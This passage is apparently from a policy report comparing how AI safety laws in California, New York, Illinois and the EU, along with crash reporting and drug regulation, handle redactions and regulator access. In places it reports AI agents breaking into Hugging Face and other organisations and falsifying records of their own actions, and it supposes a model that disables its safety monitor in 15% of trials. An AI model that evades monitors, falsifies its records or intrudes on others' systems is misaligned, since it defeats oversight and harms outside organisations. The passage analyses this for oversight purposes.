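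Google had made both promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. About three weeks later it published a six-page card, which critics said had too little detail about safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the promises included no clear deadline and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a card was good enough.

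The following month, California passed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53. In its findings, the legislature credited the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all developers report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient". The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new model. Deploying means making the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google probably could not have used that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since paying subscribers had access from the start. But the six-page card might have met the requirements if Google had published it on time, because the law requires only summaries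 of the risk assessments and their results.

### One redaction rule in three states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though SB 315's duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both copy California's redaction rule almost word for word.

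Under that rule, a developer may redact documents the law requires it to publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version and keep the redacted information for five years.

SB 53 permits redaction on fewer grounds than companies use voluntarily. It covers trade secrets but not commercially sensitive information in general. In early 2026, METR found that Anthropic had labelled a commercially sensitive passage as intellectual property. The wrong label had no legal effect, but the same redaction might be unlawful in a document published under SB 53. Redactions under the law must also be "necessary". Protecting a secret training method may justify removing a description of the method, but it does not obviously justify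 removing a test score that reveals nothing about it.

The duty to describe each redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases as "where possible". Some exception is unavoidable, since an exact description can reveal the secret. But this one is a loophole, because the developer decides how much it can describe without revealing the secret, and the three laws don't require it to show that decision to anyone.

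None of the three laws has a balancing test like the one in the Seoul promise. If a passage contains a real trade secret, the developer may remove it even if the public has a strong need for the information. The voluntary promise was stricter on this point, at least on paper, and it also called for giving governments the information that could not be made public.

The rule does not cover Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report, because METR published that report and did not do so to comply with a state law. It probably does not cover a risk report that a company publishes only under its own policy, either.

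An even larger gap comes from the word "summaries", which makes it easier to omit a result without notice than to redact it openly. A developer that deletes a result from a finished report must describe the redaction. If it instead writes a shorter summary without the result, it has arguably redacted nothing, so it need not mark the omission or keep the missing text.

The main legal protection against such omissions is a separate ban, in all three laws, on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. A company that publishes a 3% failure rate while withholding a 15% rate for the same model could violate the ban, even though the 3% is accurate. A court would then have to decide whether the statement was materially misleading. But the ban does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Someone also has to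 discover the second figure before anyone can sue.

### What state officials receive

Under the three state laws, no official automatically receives the unredacted version of a published report. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. New York has a similar duty, but the new office in its Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three months. In Illinois, the state's emergency agency must agree to such a change.

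These summaries matter because they cover models that the public may never hear of. Martinez, in the American University Business Law Review, points out that California's right to redact applies only to published documents. A developer therefore has no express right to redact what it sends to the state. In practice it hardly needs one, because it writes the summary itself and the law gives the office no express power to request the underlying assessment.

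New York nearly had a stronger rule. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill would have let the state's attorney general read the unredacted version of each company's safety protocol. The list of permitted redactions in that bill, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, was at least as lenient as the final one and also covered the privacy of employees and customers. The final version drops the attorney general's access to match California's law. But it lets the new office consider further reporting rules, including one that would require developers to send it their safety frameworks, so New York could restore part of the original rule without passing another law.

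Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition is narrow, since most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that the attack on Hugging Face fit none of these categories, since nobody was hurt and the agents' target was another company. Other lawyers could reply that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. The developer first decides whether an incident is reportable, and if it decides that it isn't, the state receives no report to review.

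New York and Illinois count the reporting deadline from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone the deadline by delaying its own formal finding.

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests. New York's exemption for the assessments cites the wrong section of the act, apparently because the drafters moved the assessment duty and forgot to update the reference. A requester might use this error to argue for the release of an assessment, but a court could still protect it as a trade secret. From 2027, California will publish an annual report that combines incidents and omits company names. New York will do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

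### The auditor in Illinois

Only Illinois gives an outsider access to the full text. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the state's law the first to require independent third-party safety audits of the most advanced models. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditer every year and give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, without taking notes or copies.

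The auditor checks the company's compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so it has to consider whether each redaction was necessary and properly described. It can report an unjustified redaction as a "material deviation". METR could do something similar for Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it.

The Illinois auditor's review is narrower than METR's. METR asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion about risk, while the auditor asks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass if it followed that framework.

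The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Both may request access to the report, but the act makes that access subject to redactions too.

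Oddly, the legislature trusted a private firm with the full text but not the officials who enforce the law. In the same act, it exempted any unredacted audit report those officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests that it expected them to have one sometimes. They would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get it. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but it must keep the text behind ordinary redactions for only five years, regardless of deployment. A company could therefore lawfully destroy that text while people were still using the model.

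### What the European AI Office can read

The European Union takes nearly the opposite approach, giving the regulator much more information and promising the public less. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

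That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, "unredacted" access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also give the office a Model Report, which contains the risk assessment for a particular model, by the time the model goes on sale. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The Code allows redactions in the office's copy only where national security law requires them.

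The Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Random samples would have helped METR at OpenAI, where the company's own searches determined which transcripts METR saw at first. But if 7% of transcripts contained falsified records, someone who read only five would miss the problem about 70% of the time, so the office would need to ask for more.

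The public gets a summary of the framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards, along with sensitive commercial information, a broader category than California's trade secrets. The Code does not require them to mark or explain each gap. A European reader may therefore know less about what is missing than a Californian one, while the European regulator knows much more than the Californian one. (A company that sells in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules, so in practice the Californian markings are available to everyone.)

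Companies can accept the wider access because the information stays confidential. Samwald and colleagues note that the AI Office must handle what it receives under Article 78 of the AI Act, which obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. People can still request documents under the EU's general law on public access, but the Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The requester can challenge a refusal in the EU's courts. METR's redaction summaries tell the public whether a company's cuts were material, but the Code does not require the AI Office to do so.

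The AI Office can also ask for more than the standard documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, in the version of July 2026, the Commission may request any additional information it needs to assess whether a company is complying. The request must specify the information it wants and set a deadline. Lawyers may send the answers, but the company remains fully responsible for them. The request must also warn of fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whereas a company that gave METR a misleading answer would have risked little more than losing METR's goodwill.

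The power works best on gaps that officials already suspect, because they cannot "specify" a secret second test without knowing that it exists. They could instead copy the last item on METR's assurance checklist and ask a company to confirm that it has withheld nothing else essential to judging the risk. A knowingly incomplete answer could then lead to a fine.

The EU's maximum fines are also far higher than the states'. EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's stop at $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). New York's stop at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly had the same limits. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation would be $1 million,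 or 0.005% of sales. A company might well prefer to pay a state fine rather than disclose a valuable secret.

### The Commission's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and, within about ten weeks, had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office acted after AI agents from each company had broken into outside organisations and the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

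OpenAI could have refused METR, but the AI Office could legally insist when it found the evidence inadequate. The public has learned very little from the exchange so far because Virkkunen named three subjects but not the questions.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, citing its exemption for research. The Act does not apply to the research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Almost all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI has a serious argument that the exemption applies.

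One good reply is that the Act does not extend the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, and a test whose agents break into another company's servers has reached real-world systems, even though OpenAI did not plan it. Another is that the Commission may request any information it needs to judge a company's compliance, and how a company contains one model in testing is some evidence of how it manages the others. Signatories of the Code have also agreed that they should assess risk during development as well as after release.

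If the lawyers are right, a company could answer a question about its most capable internal model by saying that the model is not on the market, and the AI Office would know little more about it than the public does.

By early December both companies had replied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the answers and could open formal investigations as soon as that month. Because the law binds the Commission's officials to confidentiality, Anthropic and OpenAI may give them evidence that the companies have withheld from everyone else, including Byrne's committee in Britain.

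### Who could learn what was removed

The hypothetical model that switched off its monitor in 15% of trials after an extra week of training shows how the regimes differ. Suppose the developer releases this version and redacts the 15% figure from its public report, citing trade secrets.

| Regime | What the public sees | Who outside the company could read the 15% |
|---|---|---|
| California | A marked gap and a brief reason | The attorney general, by investigating or suing |
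| New York | A marked gap and a brief reason | The attorney general, by investigating or suing |
| Illinois, from 2028 | A marked gap, a brief reason and a redacted audit report | The auditor, and the attorney general by investigating or suing |
| EU, under the Code | A summary that need not mark the gap | The AI Office, at release or a few weeks later |

State attorneys general have real power when they choose to use it, as California's did in subpoenaing OpenAI. But they need a reason to open an investigation, and a redaction labelled "trade secret" is a weak one. Members of the public can't sue either. New York's act expressly rules out private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties.

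An employee may supply the reason. The three states protect certain staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities, and an unnecessary redaction is a violation. Illinois's engrossed bill lets them use the attorney general's workplace hotline. Someone who ran the second test would know the 15% figure and would know that it revealed nothing about the training method. This is probably the most likely way for an American official to learn of the figure, but it depends on an engineer taking a considerable personal risk over one number.

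In the original version of the example, the developer keeps the further-trained model for its own staff, and all four regimes cover this model least even though it is the riskiest. American law then requires no public report on it, and the result might appear only in the quarterly summary to the state, if the developer decides to include it. In Europe the model is not on the market, so the AI Office would have to ask for the result and perhaps argue over its right to do so.

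### Where the developer has the last word

Although a court could review almost every choice a developer makes under these laws, several are effectively final because nobody who could challenge them will know enough to do so.

The developer's most important decision is what to put in a summary, because anything it omits there is left out before redaction begins and leaves no trace. The developer also decides whether an event amounts to a critical safety incident and, in the American states, whether a cut is "necessary" and how much it can safely say about the cut. In Illinois, it will no longer have sole control over the decision about necessity in 2028. It will still edit the audit report before officials read it, but would struggle to find a lawful ground for deleting a plain finding that one of its redactions was unjustified.

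In Europe, the developer has much less control over what the AI Office sees, because the office starts with the full report and can demand more. The developer keeps nearly complete control over what the public reads. An official who thought the public summary misleading could press the company to change it, but a citizen would see no redaction marks showing where something had been left out.

### What a judge can add

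American law already lets people challenge redactions without first seeing the redacted material. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency may withhold material that falls under one of nine exemptions. If the requester sues, the agency must prove that the exemption applies, and the judge decides the question without deferring to the agency's original decision.

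The requester has to argue about a document that only the other side has read. In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen*. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, wanted government reports on how well agencies managed their staff, and the government had refused with broad claims of exemption. The court ordered the government to itemise what it was withholding and to match each item to a specific exemption and reason. Lawyers now call this list a Vaughn index. If the list leaves doubts, the judge can read the documents privately, which is called *in camera* review.

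An entry for the invented test result might read, "Page 14, one figure (the share of trials in which the model disabled its monitor), withheld as confidential commercial information because a competitor could use it to ..." The agency has to complete that explanation, which would be easy for a paragraph about the training method but quite hard for the figure alone. It must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part, so it cannot withhold a whole page because one line contains a secret.

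The state AI laws adopt the first half of this procedure. They require developers to describe the character and justification of each redaction, which produces something like an index entry, but no judge is in place to test it. In the British dispute, Byrne's first letter in effect invited Anthropic to supply a Vaughn index. White gave a single reason for every redaction, the kind of answer that the court in *Vaughn* rejected.

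The states also weakened the usual checks by exempting whole classes of documents from their public-records laws. In a dispute over an ordinary record, a judge can review the document line by line. For an incident report under SB 53, the judge mainly has to decide whether the document is an incident report. If it is, its harmless sentences stay secret along with the dangerous ones.

Even if the federal procedure applied, it would cover only records that a federal agency holds, not test results that stay on a developer's servers. The exemption for business secrets also became easier to claim in 2019, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that a company does not have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to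 do the same.

The judge also decides only whether the information is confidential, without weighing the public's need for it. A material fact about a model's risk could therefore qualify as confidential and stay hidden. A Vaughn index with private review is a good way to catch false or careless claims of confidentiality, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a genuine secret is important enough to disclose. Cases can also take years, and the developer may replace the model several times before they end.

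### The federal testing framework

The federal government has its own arrangement for early access to models, and its rules are not public. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a different practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

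In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding information about how the framework operates. Officials may have sound reasons to hide individual tests, since a published test for bioweapons knowledge could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Those reasons hardly apply to the framework's basic terms, such as which models it includes, what a developer must hand over and who decides whether to delay a release.

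This secrecy changes the problem that the state laws were meant to solve. A developer may have shown the government everything, including the 15% figure, but the public would not know whether officials had seen it, ignored it or delayed a release because of it. A developer could also cite federal testing to reassure the public, and no one could check how demanding the tests were.

The Freedom of Information Act applies to the framework's documents because the federal government holds them. A requester who sued could demand an index of the documents, though the government could claim exemptions for classified material, internal deliberations and business secrets. In sensitive cases, it may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, in which case it would not provide an index.

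## Crash evidence from Cruise and Tesla

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021, so disputes over missing evidence have gone further in that industry than in AI. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), did not tell its main regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Tesla gives NHTSA written accounts of its crashes but keeps most of those accounts from the public.

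### Twenty feet after the first stop

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over. According to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023), it travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before stopping again.

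Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials, and filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. It found that a Cruise director had posted a message about the second movement on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day.

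Executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for a collision the Nissan had started. Staff showed reporters a 21-second clip that did not show the dragging, and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They were still saying this on the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging. The car did stop at that point, but the statement omitted that it then set off again.

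| Audience | What Cruise gave it on 3 October | When it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip without the dragging and the "complete stop" statement | By 6 October, when *Forbes* reported a local politician's account |
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, then the full file at 1:40 p.m. | When it watched the file |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | A video, though the two sides disagree about how much of it played | Later, from another agency |
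| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees | 3 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone asked. They planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards another Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

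The plan was poor even with a good connection, because the video showed nine camera views at once and the dragging was visible in one of them. A Cruise vice-president who helped present the video to the mayor's office that morning told Quinn Emanuel that she had not noticed the dragging. An official seeing the video for the first time could easily have missed it too.

### Which video the DMV saw

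The California DMV said that the footage it saw at a meeting on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA, and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's spokesperson disputed this account, telling CalMatters (2023) that staff had shown the DMV "the complete video multiple times". The Highway Patrol, which had also attended the meeting, supported the DMV's account.

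Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had used. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a full video that froze at the first stop would look to the DMV like one that ended there. Even then, Cruise would have been wrong to say it had shown the complete video, and on either account its staff did not mention the dragging.

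The firm did not interview the regulators, so it heard only one side of the meeting firsthand. It also worked for both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. GM's role was important because Cruise consulted GM before first describing the dragging to NHTSA in writing.

### When an omission makes a report false

Cruise filed its first written report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he was unaware of the dragging wrote the draft, and a lawyer who knew about it proposed edits. The phrase "launching the pedestrian" became "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody added a mention of the dragging. Cruise repeated the account in a second report on 10 October and said there were no updates.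 Only the third report, due 30 days after the crash, mentioned the dragging.

In the meeting, Cruise failed to point out a fact that it knew and the officials did not. That was a serious failure of candour, because NHTSA had emailed beforehand to ask how the car had moved before and after the impact, and whether Cruise's systems or remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped underneath. The written report omitted something that NHTSA's reporting order specifically required. Prosecutors treated the report as a false record, which did not require finding an untrue sentence in it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* explains that the omission made the report inaccurate under NHTSA's requirements. The charge also included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

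The detailed instructions made the charge much easier to bring. If the law had asked only for a summary, as the state AI laws do, a prosecutor would have had fewer requirements to check the report against.

Quinn Emanuel found in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted the charge, including the intent to "influence" an investigation. The law firm had reasonably argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA was unlikely to have sent it the video, but a company can intend to influence an investigation without hiding a fact completely. Although a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, the admission still makes Quinn Emanuel's finding look generous to its client.

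The authorities imposed these penalties:

- On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment, effective immediately, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).
- In June 2024, Cruise settled with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, for $112,500, a sum reported in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
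- In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise also had to submit a plan for better reporting, CarPro notes.
- In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, federal prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

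The payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of GM's size. The suspension did far more damage, because Cruise stopped all its driverless operations, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. The DMV acted within about three weeks, without having to prove intent, while the criminal case took more than a year. The DMV acted partly because of Cruise's silence, but it also doubted that the cars could respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and might have suspended them even if Cruise had been candid.

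### Tesla's blacked-out narratives

NHTSA's request for the Cruise video had "CBI", short for confidential business information, in its subject line. On the afternoon of 3 October, NHTSA had the evidence of the dragging in a confidential file. The agency normally publishes the written narratives in crash reports, so a complete narrative would have disclosed the dragging to the public as well.

Tesla files crash narratives but asks NHTSA to keep them confidential. Most concern Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving", driver-assistance systems that require a person to supervise the car. Carmakers must report a crash if such a system was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) counts nearly 4,000 such reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla's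 share doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous, since its customers probably drive more miles using driver assistance than other carmakers' customers do.

NHTSA can read the whole report, but the public can see only the city, month, time, vehicle, road type and speed before the crash. The narrative, the software version, and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for are hidden. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its narratives, which would leave about four readable. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Lambert has used the public fields to match reports with local news stories about fatal crashes, but news stories seldom include what the software did.

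The redacted narrative can be the most important part of a crash report. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The cause could have been a software error, the driver or a mechanical fault, and these explanations have very different implications for other Tesla owners.

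Tesla argued in court that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. They probably could, but buyers and other road users also want to know how well Tesla's systems work. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers data on eight crashes, makes the stronger argument that the files would reveal how its technology works, which data points its cars record and how the company investigates incidents. Engineering files like these could help a competitor much more than a paragraph describing a crash into a fence.

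The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a federal judge ruled on 25 March 2026 that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives and version data. NHTSA had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information, and the judge left open whether it could withhold the field about where Tesla's system was designed to work. (That field was still redacted in September.)

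The judge looked at how Tesla customarily treats its own information, so it did not matter that other carmakers publish theirs. NHTSA had also routinely granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, and the judge held that Tesla could reasonably rely on that practice. A company that has always kept its narratives secret therefore has a better legal claim than one that used to publish them, even if the narratives contain the same information.

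### What the robotaxi reports contained

Tesla at first took the same approach with its robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. Waymo, Zoox and every other operator of automated cars gave the public detailed crash narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla withdrew its confidentiality claims over all 17 of its robotaxi narratives in May 2026, weeks after the court ruling.

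In nine of the 17 crashes, another road user or, in one case, a dog ran into the Tesla. In the other eight, the Tesla hit a stationary object, such as a metal chain, an electrical pole or a parked tow truck. A remote operator was driving in two of those eight, hitting a fence at 8 mph in one and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. From the crash count alone, nobody could have known that about half the crashes began with somebody else's mistake, or that a remote operator had caused two.

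So the secrecy had hidden both facts that helped Tesla and facts that embarrassed it. The narratives also contain little that a rival could copy. This weakens Tesla's case for hiding the driver-assistance narratives, though some of those may describe software failures in more detail.

Tesla has kept its newer robotaxi crash narratives public. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a car that hit a tree stump in May while a remote operator was driving. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September account of a robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. A passenger later reported seeking medical care.

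Waymo's openness makes its broader safety claims easier to check. Fortune (2026) cited a record of 127 million autonomous miles with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo later analyzed more than 270 million miles and found 82% fewer. Both comparisons depend on Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, but outsiders can at least read what happened in each reported crash.

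### Evidence that only the regulator can read

Even when the public cannot see a Tesla crash narrative, NHTSA can use it to ask for more data, open an investigation or seek a recall. In the Cruise case, the DMV could not act on the dragging until it learned of it from another agency. A regulator needs accurate reports, a way to cross-check them and penalties for omissions, none of which requires publication.

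Tesla has also submitted crash reports to NHTSA late. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) opened an audit into the delays, which in some cases lasted months. NHTSA can also reduce the evidence it receives by requiring less of it. When the government renewed the reporting order in 2025, Consumer Reports objected that the new version dropped some crashes that companies previously had to report.

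If only the regulator can read the evidence, the public has to trust the regulator's judgment. Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about whether its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's response contained none of the answers. NHTSA may have examined the answers rigorously, but the public can't tell whether it accepted a weak one.

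Secrecy from the public can also leave the regulator worse informed. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in October 2023, it cited four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which it had learned about only from social media. San Francisco's police and firefighters knew about the dragging, so any of them who read Cruise's first narrative could have noticed what it left out. A witness to a Tesla driver-assistance crash cannot spot such an omission and correct the record, because the narrative is blacked out.

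## Clinical trial data and drug approval letters

Like NHTSA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, receives far more evidence than the public at first sees. But the EMA makes drug companies justify every passage they want to hide for commercial reasons, and it rejects most of their proposals, whereas NHTSA has routinely granted Tesla's requests for secrecy.

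The main document is the clinical study report, a company's full account of one trial. It contains the trial plan, statistical methods and results tables, and can run to thousands of pages.

### How the agency rules on a redaction

Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes these reports once it has finished assessing a drug, even if it rejects the application or the company withdraws it. A drug company therefore cannot hide its trials by withdrawing, whereas an AI company could have hidden evidence by withdrawing from METR's 2026 assessment.

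The company proposes what to black out, but the agency takes the lead in deciding which documents to publish. It starts the process by drafting a list of them and sending it to the company for agreement, according to webinar slides from the EMA (2023).

The company then submits the reports with its proposed cuts marked but still legible, along with a table that justifies each one. Certara, which helps drug companies prepare these files, advises that the justification should explain how disclosure would undermine the company's economic interests. An invented entry might state that page 212 describes a new laboratory method, that no competitor has it, and that the company plans to use it on two more drugs. The words "commercially sensitive" would not be enough. (Companies protect patients' identities through a separate process of anonymisation.)

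The EMA accepts or rejects each redaction a company proposes. According to EMA slides, it usually rejects one because the information is already public, often in the agency's own assessment of the drug, or because the justification is too weak. Mondaq notes that the agency also refuses to let companies black out entire paragraphs or pages. A company can argue back, but the agency decides, and a company that still objects has to ask a court to stop publication. The deadline for publishing is 120 days after the EMA's scientific committee's opinion on the drug.

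One kind of redaction is only temporary. EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance* describes new rules for interim results from trials that are still "blinded", meaning that patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug. Publishing those results could spoil the trial, but this reason for withholding them no longer applies once the trial ends. An AI developer could make a similar case for hiding the questions in a safety test, but only while it still uses the test.

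### How many cuts survive

The most detailed figures come from medicines for Covid-19. The EMA published the reports from 46 procedures. Companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of them, and the EMA accepted some in three. Only 21 pages had any commercial redaction. The agency puts this at 0.01% of the total, which implies that it published roughly 200,000 pages. Its 2018 annual report gave the same share. Pink Sheet's *EMA Rejects 76% Of Requests To Label Info In Clinical Reports* gives an earlier rejection rate, but that rate counts individual proposals, so it is not directly comparable with three procedures out of seven.

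Rejected requests explain only part of the low total, because companies asked for no commercial redactions in 39 of the 46 procedures. Companies may have learned that weak requests fail, or their reports may have contained few secrets. The figures also cannot rule out that companies write reports more guardedly when they expect the public to read them, which would leave the regulator worse informed too.

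The EMA suspended most publication under the policy in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, but it published data on Covid-19 medicines during the pandemic. In September 2023 it restarted the policy for medicines with a new active substance, and in 2025 it added other new applications and major extensions, such as new uses for an existing drug. The 2025 expansion originally included records of individual patients, but Certara reports that the agency has left them out for now.

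### The courts refuse a presumption of secrecy

Two companies tried to keep entire reports confidential instead of defending specific passages. PTC Therapeutics objected when the EMA decided to give a third party a study report on Translarna, the company's drug for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The EMA had already redacted some details from both sets of documents. The companies argued for a legal presumption that the entire reports were confidential, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

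The General Court (2018) rejected PTC's argument. On appeal, Gerard Hogan, the advocate general who advised the higher court, sided with the companies. He thought the General Court had made a legal error and that releasing the report would harm PTC's commercial interests, although LexBlog notes that in his view the EMA did not have to rely on a presumption of confidentiality. In January 2020 the Court of Justice departed from his advice and upheld both of the EMA's decisions (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*).

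The court held that an EU institution may sometimes presume that a class of documents is confidential, but does not have to. If it examines each document instead, the company must show how releasing particular passages would cause specific, foreseeable harm. A general risk that a competitor could misuse the report is not enough. As in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, the burden falls on a party that has read the document.

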